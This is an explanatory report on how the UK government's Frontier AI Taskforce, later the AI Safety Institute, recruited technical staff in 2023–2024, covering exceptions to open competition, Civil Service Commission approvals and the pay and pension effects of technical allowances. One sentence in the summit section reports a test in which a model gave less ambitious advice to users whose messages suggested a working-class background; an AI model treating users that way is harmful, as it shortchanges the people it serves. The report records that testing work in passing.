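# How the UK Government Hired Its Frontier AI Research Team in 2023–2024

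## The team the government set out to build

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a British government team that spent much of 2023 hiring machine learning researchers to test frontier AI for dangers. Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, which only a few companies build. The taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry of about 1,500 civil servants. When the taskforce's chair arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience. By May 2024 the team had become the AI Safety Institute and had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

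The body has had four names. Ministers launched it as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large systems, trained on huge amounts of text, images and other data, that people can put to many uses, and they underlie products such as ChatGPT. Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The "UK AI Taskforce" is a different body. The government created it in July 2026, with a brief to look for growth, when it broke up DSIT and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, as MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

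On 24 April 2023, before the Taskforce had hired its team, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan gave it £100 million in start-up funding, announced in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. Accounts differ on how long the money had to last. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, spoke of five years in evidence that September to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, published as *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Emran Mian, who was better placed to know as the DSIT director general in charge of digital technologies, told MPs in November that it covered that financial year and the next, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). When the Taskforce became the Institute, the government promised to keep annual funding at its 2024–25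 level to the end of the decade, as long as the Institute could show that it still needed the money.

### What the Taskforce was for

Safety testing was only part of the original plan. The April announcement was mostly about adoption. Ministers wanted "sovereign" British capability in foundation models, and they expected to spend the money on computing infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months. The emphasis had moved by 18 June, when the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named the chair and put safety research ahead of everything else for the coming months. In September Hogarth told the Lords committee that the money had so far gone mainly on recruiting researchers.

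The team kept its older aims into the autumn. In late September a minister, Viscount Camrose, still described its mission as both helping the public and private sectors to use AI and evaluating the risks of AI, in a written answer reproduced as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He added that the Taskforce was not competing with the AI companies to build models. In November, ministers gave the AI Safety Institute the testing and safety research, and left public-sector uses of AI and general British capability with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

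The main argument for testing inside government was that companies should not be "marking their own homework", a phrase nearly everyone involved used. Hogarth's example to the Lords was the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI summarised its own safety tests and explained why it thought the model was fit for release. He called this an earnest effort but said that relying on such efforts was untenable for a technology of this consequence.

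Matt Clifford, the investor who represented Sunak in preparing the international AI summit that autumn, gave MPs a more commercial version of the argument. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for about six months, mostly with its own staff. Clifford argued that it could wait that long because it had no serious rival at the time, and that a company with rivals loses potential customers each month it spends testing. Companies also lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that a government holds, so there are some things they cannot properly test for. Mian also argued that the science of evaluating models was so young that there was a strong case for public funding, whoever ended up doing the tests.

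The government needed unusual hiring because, according to Hogarth, ordinary officials could not do the work. To find out how much a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, evaluators have to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen material) and test the limits of its abilities. This takes people who have worked on such models before. Hogarth summed up the aim as "state capacity". He told the committee that Britain had managed to set rules for embryology because universities and public bodies already understood the science, whereas in AI some of the leading academics had left for private companies and frontier research had moved with them.

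Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, objected that the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and said it sounded like a single-discipline team. Hogarth asked for patience, saying that new organisations that try to do everything at once get nothing done and that the national security risks had to come first. That is a reasonable way to run a start-up, but it means the government chose a narrow team on purpose, and the later claims about how fast the team grew cover only one kind of specialist.

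Even a good team would have limited power. The Institute is not a regulator, has no say over whether a company releases a model, and does not certify models as safe. Its access to models rested on promises from the companies. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak got those promises from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at a meeting in Downing Street in May 2023, before anyone had settled the technical details. Officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request.

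### One researcher in June 2023

In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 7 September, Hogarth wrote that DSIT had "just one frontier AI researcher", with three years of experience in the field, when he arrived in June. This is the starting point for every later comparison.

Nitarshan Rajkumar had been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco and an AI researcher at Mila, the institute in Montréal, before starting a PhD at Cambridge, according to his profile page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Donelan recruited him, and Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar "put his PhD on pause" to join the department in April 2023. He then did much of the early hiring with Hogarth.

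Accounts of Rajkumar's background differ slightly. Hogarth told the Lords that Rajkumar had dropped out of his PhD, but the Oxford page, written after he left government, still lists him as a PhD candidate, so "paused" is probably right. Hogarth also called him the Secretary of State's "special adviser", which in Whitehall normally means a minister's political appointee; the Oxford page gives his title as "Senior Policy Adviser". The April 2023 start date is also uncertain. When Rajkumar left in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he had advised the department and its predecessor for two years, a figure he also used himself. That would mean his government work began in the summer of 2022. He may have advised from outside before joining properly in April 2023, though this isn't stated in either account.

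The figure of one counts only employees of a single department who had experience with frontier models. It leaves out specialists elsewhere in government, including the Downing Street data science team that helped supply the Taskforce with computing power, and academics who advised ministers without being on the payroll. Lawrence, who sat beside Hogarth at the Lords hearing, said he felt "a little annoyed" by talk of missing expertise, having worked with government for seven years. He also compared the Taskforce's £100 million with the roughly £7 billion a year that UKRI, the national research funder, was spending.

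Both men can be right. Advice from professors is some help in writing policy, but it does not give a department people who can spend weeks probing an unreleased model. If only those people are counted, one is a believable number, and Lawrence did not dispute it. It is also a convenient baseline, because almost any hiring would multiply it.

### Who had authority

Ian Hogarth had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the investment fund Plural, and had co-written an annual survey of the AI industry since 2018. His term as chair began on 12 June 2023, according to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He was unpaid and kept his existing job. He had invested in more than 50 AI companies, as TIME's profile *Ian Hogarth* (2023) noted, so he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary (its most senior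 official), reviewed each of his investments and agreed which he would have to sell.

Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and to the Secretary of State for DSIT. He told the Lords that his instructions were, "Rapidly build out a research team". A direct line to the Prime Minister is rare for someone running a small unit in a new department, and it let Hogarth bypass officials who might otherwise have delayed the work. It mattered even more because the Secretary of State kept changing: Donelan held the post in April, Chloe Smith in June, and Donelan again by September.

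The man with the mandate to hire did not control the budget. Munby was the Accounting Officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for how a department spends its funds, and DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for the Taskforce, as for the rest of the department. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, described two groups working side by side: the research team, and a team of civil servants under a Senior Responsible Officer in DSIT, who reported to Munby. Anyone recruited to the research team would therefore need terms that the department could defend.

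Ollie Ilott moved from Downing Street to run the civil service side of the Taskforce as its director. He had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, the small group of officials who handle home affairs for him. Earlier, he had worked on the Brexit negotiations and legislation, and in 2020 he had been in charge of COVID strategy at the Cabinet Office. Hogarth introduced him in the September report as someone with a reputation for recruiting and shaping teams. Ilott had little or no background in AI research, but the job didn't require one. He knew how to get a decision through Whitehall, and he worked with Hogarth, who knew the researchers and the companies.

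### The summit deadline

Sunak had told the company heads in May that Britain would hold an international summit on AI safety that autumn. The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, a little over 20 weeks after Hogarth's term began, and ran for two days.

Mian called the November summit "an important test" and told MPs that the department had wanted early findings ready to present there, so the researchers had to be in post and working well before then. Presentations of the Taskforce's work opened the roundtables. Clifford described one that showed a model giving less ambitious advice when the user's messages suggested a working-class background. Mian acknowledged that much of this work had not been peer reviewed.

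The deadline also helped with recruitment, since Hogarth could offer researchers a visible occasion attended by heads of government. He used it in an open appeal for applicants in the September report, with eight weeks to go. In both that report and his evidence to the Lords five days later, he referred to 11 weeks' work. Counting from the formal start of his term gives 12 weeks for the report and 13 for the hearing. The "11 weeks" in many accounts of the hiring is therefore an approximation, though the difference is too small to change the overall picture.

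Hogarth published further progress reports every few months, one just before the summit (Hogarth, 2023) and one after it (Hogarth, 2024, in *AI Safety Institute*). Most of the later dates come from these and the Institute's fourth report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Ministers announce £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce; Rajkumar joins DSIT |
| May 2023 | Sunak asks the heads of three AI companies for access to models before release |
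| 12 June 2023 | Hogarth's term as chair begins; the government announces it on 18 June |
| July 2023 | Hogarth and Rajkumar start hiring researchers |
| 7 September 2023 | First progress report; the Taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce; Hogarth announces Ilott as director |
| 30 October 2023 | Second progress report |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; the Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute the same month |
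| 5 February 2024 | Third progress report, with two new research directors and the first tests of models before release |
| May 2024 | Fourth progress report, with more than 30 technical researchers and Jade Leung as chief technology officer |

### A start-up under the ordinary rules

Hogarth opened the September report by calling the Taskforce "a start-up inside government", but according to the "Background" section at the end, it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Its spending went through the same Treasury controls as the rest of DSIT's. Its appointees were subject to the department's conflicts of interest policy and, when they left, to the business appointment rules, which restrict the jobs people can take straight after government. Those restrictions mattered to researchers who were thinking of going back to an AI company in a year or two.

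This fits poorly with ministers' promise in June that the Taskforce would have the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's COVID vaccines. By September, any agility it had came from the Prime Minister's interest and from capable officials. The published arrangements did not exempt it from the rules on staff, three of which mattered most for a team that had to hire quickly.

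The subject made security vetting unavoidable. The government argued that it should do the tests itself because some of them need very sensitive knowledge about weapons and attacks. People have to pass checks before they can handle such material. Pay was another problem, because civil service salaries follow grade, and Hogarth told the Lords that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. Open competition was also an obstacle, because Hogarth needed researchers in time to have something to show at Bletchley. Unless an exception applies, the law requires a department to advertise a civil service post and choose on merit from those who apply.

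## Appointing people without an open competition

Section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires departments to select people from outside the civil service "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Act exempts a few posts, including ambassadors and ministers' special advisers, and lets an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, exempt others. The Act itself does not exempt AI researchers, so for each one it hired from outside, DSIT had to either run a competition or use an exception the Commission allowed.

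### What a competition involves

The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018), which departments must follow, defines merit as appointing the best available person, judged against criteria the department has published. Fair means assessing candidates without bias and treating them consistently. Open means advertising the job publicly and letting anyone apply. An appointment that fails any of these requirements is unlawful unless an exception covers it.

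The department sets up a panel of at least two people, chaired by a civil servant or, for the most senior jobs, a Civil Service Commissioner. Before the advert goes out, the chair approves the criteria, timetable and pay. For one post or a few, the panel ranks everyone it thinks could do the job, and the department must make its offer to the person at the top. If that person declines, the department goes to the next on the list or closes the competition. It may not skip down the list to someone who seems a better "fit", according to the Civil Service Commission's *FAQs and Guidance* (2021), and it may not close an advert early because enough good people have applied. It also needs the Commission's permission to pay more than 20% above the advertised salary, because advertising the higher salary might have attracted stronger candidates.

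An open competition didn't suit Hogarth because he was looking for a small number of people who already had well-paid jobs, and some of them would want to negotiate. A candidate with another offer might not wait for a panel to finish ranking the rest. But the rules are more flexible than their reputation suggests. The Commission accepts that there is no single right process, does not require an interview, and lets the length of advertising depend on the job market. A department in a hurry could run a quick competition, so DSIT's case for avoiding one had to rest on how scarce the researchers were and how soon it needed them.

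### The exceptions open to DSIT

Section 12 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* lets the Commission write exceptions into its rulebook to meet the needs of the civil service or to let the civil service take part in a government employment initiative. Only the first ground could apply to hiring AI researchers. The section also lets the Commission define an exception by type of job or by circumstances, and leave some of the decisions to departments.

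There are ten exceptions. Most of them cover situations such as the return of former civil servants or the transfer of a whole organisation into government. Three could have fitted the Taskforce:

- **Temporary appointments (Exception 1).** A department may appoint someone for up to two years where the urgency of the need, or the short life of the job, makes a full competition impracticable or disproportionate.
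- **Secondments (Exception 3).** A department may borrow someone from an outside employer, such as a university or a company, for up to two years.
- **Highly specialist skills (Exception 4).** A department may appoint someone for up to two years if the civil service lacks the skills and an open competition would probably not find the right people in time.

The exception for specialist skills seems to fit Hogarth's problem almost exactly. It was fairly new, and *Departments to get new freedoms on ‘highly specialist’ appointments* (Dunton, 2018) presents it as a way for departments to avoid competitions that looked pointless in the time available. Departments rarely use it. In its annual report for 2024–25, the Civil Service Commission (2025) counted 461 requests for exceptions, of which five were for specialist skills, 180 for temporary appointments and 227 for secondments.

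The Institute's appointees on the Commission's 2025 list also came in as temporary staff. The Commission has given no reason for this, but a department has to prove less to use the temporary route. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) notes that the appointee does not need any unique skill. The department has to show that the need is urgent or the job short, but it does not have to address the harder question of whether anyone in government could already do the work.

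Appointments by all three routes are limited to two years unless the Commission agrees to a longer term. This legal limit explains the fixed terms in the Institute's job adverts. The Commission's guidance also bars people appointed this way from applying for internal civil service vacancies, and the rule that allows some temporary staff to become permanent covers only the junior administrative grades. A researcher who wanted to stay longer would have to get the Commission's approval for an extension or win an open competition.

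The rulebook also bars special advisers from taking any part in recruiting civil servants, because the Act bars them from managing any part of the civil service. Nitarshan Rajkumar was helping to recruit the team when Hogarth called him a special adviser. If he had legally held that post, his part in the hiring would have broken the rules. But the title on his Oxford profile fits an ordinary official, so Hogarth was probably using the term loosely.

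### When the Commission has to agree first

DSIT could grant many of these exceptions without outside approval. The Commission lets departments decide for posts below Pay Band 2, the second grade of the senior civil service, usually held by directors. As head of the department, Sarah Munby was responsible for using that power properly.

Even with the delegation, a department needs the Commission's approval beforehand to appoint anyone at Pay Band 2 or above, to keep someone for more than two years, or to give a person a new exception within 12 months of an earlier one. It also needs approval to appoint someone at any grade whose salary reaches the Pay Band 2 minimum. The salary condition was likely to matter most for a team of highly paid specialists in grades below Pay Band 2.

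The minimum rose from £95,000 to £97,000 on 1 April 2023, according to the Cabinet Office's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2023/24 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2023). The Cabinet Office backdated the increase, which it published only on 19 July, so the threshold changed in the month Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring. It rose to £98,000 in April 2024 and £100,000 a year later, according to the UK government's *SCS pay 2024 Practitioner Guide* (2024) and *SCS pay 2025 Practitioner Guide* (2025).

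Suppose that in autumn 2023 DSIT wants to give a research engineer a two-year contract at £105,000. The job is at Grade 7, below the senior civil service, so DSIT could approve the exception itself if the salary were £96,000. But £105,000 is £8,000 over the threshold, so DSIT must send the Commission a business case and wait for an answer before it makes the appointment.

Small changes to the offer can alter the outcome, because the Commission looks at the full-time rate of pay, regardless of who pays it.

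| Offer to a Grade 7 engineer, autumn 2023 | Does DSIT need the Commission's approval first? |
|---|---|
| £90,000, full time, two years | No |
| £105,000, full time, two years | Yes: the salary is above £97,000 |
| £80,000 for four days a week, two years | Yes: the full-time rate is £100,000 |
| Two-year secondment on £150,000, which the engineer's company goes on paying | Yes: the company's money counts |
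| £90,000, full time, three years | Yes: the term is longer than two years |
| £90,000, full time, six months after another exception | Yes: the gap is less than 12 months |

A department that appoints someone above the salary threshold without approval has made an unlawful appointment. Only the Commission can approve it afterwards, and the breach stays on the department's record. When the Commission audited the whole civil service in 2024–25, it found serious breaches, including failures to get approval for salaries over the threshold. It rated DSIT "fair" that year, the second of four ratings and the same as 19 other organisations, but the annual report does not link DSIT to this type of breach.

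Pay is a reasonable guide to seniority in most of the civil service. But in a team where a programmer could earn as much as a director, using pay to decide which appointments go to the regulator would mean referring fairly junior ones individually.

### Whether the technical allowance counts

The example omits that the Institute paid its specialists a base salary plus an allowance. DSIT's *UX Engineer* (2024), an advert from August, offered between £85,000 and £115,000 to someone who would design the screens and tools that researchers use to test models. Only £42,495 to £55,805 of that was base salary, and the allowance made up the rest. In a December advert, DSIT (2024) offered up to £135,000, but the top base salary was still only £68,770.

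DSIT could approve all of these appointments itself if only base salary counted, because every salary is well below the Pay Band 2 minimum. Many would need the Commission's agreement if the allowance counted as well.

The written rules don't settle whether an allowance counts as salary. They refer to "salary", and the Civil Service Commission's guidance deals with part-time work and outside employers without mentioning allowances. The current request form, on the Commission's *Exceptions Forms* page, is for appointments at Pay Band 2 "grade or FTE salary" (full-time equivalent), which is no clearer. Elsewhere in the rulebook, the Commission tells departments to advertise "total remuneration" and lists salary and allowances as separate parts of it, so on a strict reading an allowance is not salary.

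The Commission's practice suggests otherwise. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for mid-2025 lists 15 people from the Institute, all marked "PB2". Some have titles such as "Research Engineer" and "Software Engineer". The Commission explains in a footnote that the label can refer to the person's salary, the grade of the job, or both. The Institute is unlikely to have given an ordinary software engineer the rank of director, so the label probably refers to salary. On the pay scales in the December advert, an engineer could earn more than £100,000 only if the allowance was included.

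The annual report includes a similar case from elsewhere in government. The Cabinet Office's digital unit got permission to bring in secondees between Grade 7 and the lowest senior grade, all on salaries at the Pay Band 2 level. Their pay may have been made up differently because they were secondees, but the case confirms that the Commission can list people of much lower rank as "PB2".

So the allowance very probably counts. The evidence comes from 2025, though, and DSIT might have treated its first recruits differently.

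### Which route the 2023 recruits took

The public record does not show how DSIT appointed the Taskforce's first researchers, but it probably used exceptions to open competition. Hogarth and Rajkumar started hiring in July 2023 and had a team to present in early September, which would have been quick for a series of competitions with panels and merit lists. Hogarth's public appeal for applicants that September doesn't prove there was an open competition, because a lawful one also needs published criteria and a ranking of candidates.

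The adverts that mention the route are from the following year. The August 2024 advert listed four kinds of contract, for 12 to 24 months: fixed term, "Temporary (not fair and open)", loan and secondment. Loans were for existing civil servants, whose home departments had to agree to release them. "Not fair and open" meant only that DSIT was not promising to meet the full legal standard, and people could still see the job and apply. The December 2024 advert listed only a fixed-term contract, for 18 to 24 months.

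Until October 2024 the Civil Service Commission published a yearly list of the exceptions it had approved at or above Pay Band 2, which might have shown whether the Taskforce's researchers were hired by exception. *2021/22 Exceptions at and above Payband 2*, for example, includes a testing director at the health department, appointed temporarily for 20 months. No comparable entries for the Taskforce's researchers have been found. The lists would not have included anyone whom DSIT paid less than £97,000, because the department could approve those appointments itself.

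The best guess is that the government used temporary appointments for people paid below the threshold, secondments for academics who meant to return to their universities, and individual requests to the Commission for anyone paid more. The later system of advance permission probably wasn't in use in 2023, since the Commission says the Institute first brought it the problem in 2024.

### Permission in advance

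That account is the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, a short case study published on 21 January 2026. The Institute told the Commission that it was competing for some of the most sought-after people in their field, who were used to starting a new job about a week after applying. DSIT argued in its business case that the team had to work quickly towards an urgent goal and that the rest of government did not have the skills.

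An individual request to the Commission comes at a bad moment. The department has found the person it wants, and then it has to write to the regulator and wait, while other employers are free to make offers. The Commission's answer was to pilot what it calls class approvals. A class approval lets a department make several appointments by exception, under set conditions, before it knows who the people will be. The department makes its case once. After that it can appoint anyone who meets the conditions, up to an agreed number, and report the details to the Commission at regular intervals. (The Commission also gives "bulk approvals", which cover a group of people whose names it already has.)

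The conditions for the Institute covered the type of role and the selection process, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission first allowed a small number of appointments. It then monitored how the Institute used this permission, was satisfied with the reporting, and raised DSIT's allowance. It describes this as "earned autonomy" and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

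Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer, credits the arrangement with letting it compete for people whom employers around the world wanted. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, says it did this "not by lowering standards". Both helped to design the scheme and had reason to be pleased with it. The case study is good evidence that the scheme existed and grew, but it doesn't give the size of the first allowance or of the increase, or mention any appointment that the Commission questioned. It offers only Leung's and Owen's opinions on whether the Institute chose better people this way than a competition would have found.

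The approach was only partly new, though the Commission calls it "novel". The Commission's 2018 rulebook already allowed it to exempt whole "classes of appointment" in exceptional circumstances. Before the pilot, it had relaxed the rules for Brexit, letting departments recruit temporary staff in bulk for up to three years and on salaries as high as £142,500. The FDA, the union for senior civil servants, objected at the time in *Suspending open and fair competition for Brexit is ‘a worrying development’*. In 2024, apparently for the first time, the Commission made advance permission depend on how the department tested its candidates, and expanded that permission as the reports came in.

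At first only the Institute used a class approval, but others soon did too. The Commission issued ten in 2024–25, including one that let the Ministry of Defence take in Australian staff for up to five years to learn how to build and run nuclear-powered submarines.

### How many people came in this way

The clearest early figures come from two freedom-of-information requests in the summer of 2024. DSIT's *Response* (2024) of 30 August, which answered one of them, reported 13 appointments by exception in July and three more in August. The department called this number typical and said that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the Institute.

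DSIT's *Response* (2024) to the other request, published on 12 September, lists the jobs that it filled by exception between 4 July and 19 August. Five of the 15 entries are Institute technical staff, one at Grade 7 and four at the grade below. These AI testers were the largest single group, but "many" did not mean most in those weeks. The other entries include a private secretary, a communications manager and two summer interns. (DSIT's covering text puts the total at 14, and does not explain the difference.)

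These tables sort people by grade, which makes the Institute's staff look fairly junior. The Commission's 2025 list sorts by grade or salary, so similar jobs appear alongside directors. The difference may come mostly from how the two sources classify jobs, rather than from the Institute having begun to hire much more senior people.

All 15 Institute appointees on the 2025 list had temporary 24-month appointments. Their jobs range from software engineer to head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) and chief information security officer. The list's heading gives the period as April to September 2025, but six of the 15 entries are dated 24 October. The total could be too low because the Commission leaves out names it has to keep confidential.

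The other 18 people on the list were all on secondment, from programmes such as a scheme for lawyers at the competition regulator. The Institute had more entries than any other programme and was the only body on the list using class approvals to hire its own temporary staff at this level.

### The dispute over exceptions

The usual objection to exceptions is that outsiders cannot tell whether the department picked the best person. After a competition, an auditor can check the advert, criteria and ranking, whereas an exception leaves a business case that the department wrote after deciding it wanted to avoid a competition. Unsuccessful candidates also have less protection, because the Commission can take complaints about competitions, but a researcher who lost out on an exception post would have no grounds for complaint under its rules.

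There is also a risk of patronage, which caused a public row in the summer of 2024. *Appointments row* (Brecknell, 2024) reported that, after Labour won the general election that July, critics accused ministers of cronyism over a handful of senior officials with links to the party. One of them was Emily Middleton, who became a director general at DSIT to design a new digital centre for government. She appears in the same table as the Institute's five technical staff. Papers that DSIT released show that it asked for and received the Commission's approval under the exception for temporary appointments. The accusations were about party links and did not concern AI researchers. But a rule loose enough to get an engineer into post quickly can also be used to appoint a minister's ally, and the Institute was relying on it heavily.

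The Civil Service Commission (2024) responded on 30 August by writing to heads of departments, citing public trust and announcing a review. It published the results in November. Departments had made 550 appointments by exception under their own powers in July and August, about half the number expected from the previous year's figures. The Commission was "largely satisfied" with how departments had made these appointments. It found two breaches of the rules, both minor record-keeping failures at the Foreign Office.

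This is only partly reassuring, because the review relied on what departments reported about themselves and did not reopen any individual decision. It also covered only the appointments that departments could approve alone, which excluded Middleton's and that of any Institute engineer whose pay had reached the threshold. The Commission's own audit committee reviewed those more senior cases and concluded that the Commission had followed its procedures properly. In October 2024 the Commission began publishing the names monthly instead of annually, which probably did more for outside scrutiny than either review.

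In 2024–25 departments sent the Commission 126 requests for new appointments at the Pay Band 2 level. It refused none, cut back 12 and approved the rest unchanged. Critics could take this as a sign that the Commission is reluctant to refuse requests, but departments may also be resolving weak cases through discussion before submitting them, which the Commission says it prefers. The totals don't show which explanation is right.

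Defenders of exceptions can point out that they made up only about 7% of civil service appointments in 2023–24. The Commission also counts every secondment as an exception, even when the department held an open competition to find the person. The Institute advertised at least some of its jobs and interviewed for them, and the people it appointed had to follow the same code of impartiality as other civil servants. When only a handful of people are qualified for a role and most of them already have jobs, a technical interview may be a better test of merit than a long advert.

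The Institute's position is weaker on the length of its contracts. In its review, the Commission complained that some departments went straight to the two-year maximum without explaining why they couldn't hold a competition sooner. It told them to use exceptions only while a competition was impossible or impracticable, and to fill the job openly as soon as they could. The Civil Service Commission's progress check, *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026), found that 52% of organisations had carried out its recommendations in full and 48% in part. The recommendations were for appointments that departments approve themselves, so they did not strictly apply to the 15 people on the 2025 list. Still, all 15 had the full two years, with the Commission's agreement.

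There are practical reasons for that, since few people would leave a company for a six-month contract and research projects take time. But these reasons concern what attracts researchers, while the exception for temporary appointments depends on urgency or a short-lived job. Urgency was easy to show in July 2023, with a summit less than four months away. By October 2025, the Institute was almost two years old and had funding promised to the end of the decade. It was still hiring software engineers as an urgent or short-term need, although the exception for specialist skills would have described them better.

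## Paying above the civil service scale

An exception allowed DSIT to appoint a researcher without a competition, but it did not change the salary, which in the civil service depends on grade. A Grade 7 official who tests whether a chatbot will help someone make anthrax is on the same pay scale as one who writes telecoms policy. The Institute kept to those salaries and paid its specialists a technical allowance on top, which roughly doubled total pay for most of them.

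According to AISI's *Careers* page, "technical talent allowance" is just a civil service term. Staff receive the allowance with their base salary and can spend it as they like. The split does affect their pensions, because the employer's contribution depends on the base salary alone.

### Base salary and allowance

The AI Security Institute assigns each technical job a numbered level. The 2025 figures below come from its advert for a research lead, which was online by April of that year. The 2026 figures come from its advert *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which has a closing date of 6 September.

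| Level | Total pay, both years | Base, 2025 | Allowance, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
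| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The levels seem to follow ordinary civil service grades. DSIT listed one of the Institute's technical recruits at Grade 7 in the summer of 2024. *Civil service pay*, from the Institute for Government, gives median pay for Grade 6 and 7 staff in Whitehall departments as £57,030 at the Treasury to £63,040 at the Ministry of Defence, and the Level 5 base in 2025 was just under that range. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary and differ only in allowance, which let the AI institute add a more senior level without moving anyone up a grade.

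Total pay in the table is between 1.6 and 2.2 times the base. The highest multiple in any of the dated adverts is about 2.5, from November 2023, so "double" is a fair description. The Institute apparently paid at these levels as well as advertising them, since the Civil Service Commission (2025) listed research engineers at Pay Band 2.

Base salaries rose by 8% to 12% between the two adverts, but total pay did not change. At Level 7, the base rose by £5,835 and the allowance fell by the same amount. A researcher who joined in September 2026 would therefore receive the same monthly pay as under the earlier advert, with a slightly better pension.

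### How the advertised range changed

The Institute's first job adverts offered between £85,000 and £135,000, as The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* reported a week after the launch in November 2023. One advert, for a Safeguard Analysis Lead, offered a base salary of £54,710 plus an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. At the top of that range, the allowance was almost 60% of total pay.

At first, the AI Safety Institute advertised Levels 5 and 6 with a single base salary, again £54,710. For a research scientist job that closed in August 2024, it instead advertised bases from £42,495 at Level 4 to £68,770 at Level 6. The top total was still £135,000, but the employer contributed 27% of base salary to the pension at the time, so the higher base added about £3,800 a year in pension contributions for someone on that total.

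In December 2024 DSIT opened Level 3 to applicants, which lowered the bottom of the range to £65,000. By April 2025, Level 7 had raised the top to £145,000. The range was unchanged in autumn 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for technical staff states that most offers fall within it.

The range widened because the Institute added a level at each end. It did not raise pay for the levels in the middle. Levels 5 and 6 together covered £105,000 to £135,000 in the early adverts and still did in September 2026, after almost three years of inflation. Some adverts left out the new levels. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, from April 2026, has the original range of £85,000 to £135,000 because the job was open only to Levels 4 to 6.

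### Why the digital pay framework did not fit

The government already had a way to pay technologists more. Since about 2020, departments have been able to use the Digital and Data Pay Framework, formerly called DDaT (digital, data and technology). It let them add allowances of up to £10,000 a year to ordinary salaries, according to Civil Service World's *Government digital pay framework being revalorised*. Under the Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)*, the maximum depends on the person's grade and a skills assessment.

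An extra £10,000 would have raised a Level 5 researcher's pay in 2025 to £65,805, £39,195 below the lowest Level 5 package. Some departments offered more. Vacancies listed beside one of DSIT's adverts include a technical architect at the Ministry of Defence, with an allowance of up to £15,300, and a lead AI engineer at the Cabinet Office, paying £67,126 to £103,924. Neither offer would have been enough for the Institute's senior researchers.

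Some senior digital staff could also receive a much larger payment. Civil Service World's *Government digital profession given licence to offer £45k a year extra* describes a pilot of "pivotal role" allowances worth up to £45,000 a year, depending on whether staff met targets. The pilot covered only ten roles, all in the two lowest grades of the senior civil service, so a research engineer at Grade 7 was not eligible.

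According to the Institute's adverts, its technical posts are outside the framework because they need "in depth technical expertise in frontier AI safety", among other things. That description is reasonable, but many jobs inside the framework also need deep expertise, so the size of the pay gap was probably the more important reason. The Government Digital Service's *Digital, data and AI specialists* dates an update of the framework to March 2025, and the Institute kept advertising posts outside it after that.

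### What the allowance does to the pension

The employer's pension contribution is now 28.97% of base salary. For a Level 7 researcher on the 2025 scale, that works out as follows:

- On the base salary: 28.97% of £68,770 is about £19,900 a year.
- On the whole package: 28.97% of £145,000 would be about £42,000 a year.

The difference is about £22,100 a year, or £110,000 over five years. The civil service scheme is a defined benefit pension, which promises a retirement income based on pensionable pay and length of service. A researcher with pensionable pay of £68,770 builds up less than half the pension they would on £145,000.

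In an April 2026 advert for a research scientist on £85,000, the Institute listed a pension contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97% of the full salary. The same percentage of the £42,495 base salary would be £12,311. The 2024 advert for the same kind of job listed £11,473, or 27% of the base, and the careers page and later adverts also refer only to base salary. The April figure is therefore probably a mistake, and applicants who relied on it would have expected twice the contribution they were going to get. The error perhaps came from a recruitment form that applies the percentage to whatever salary is entered.

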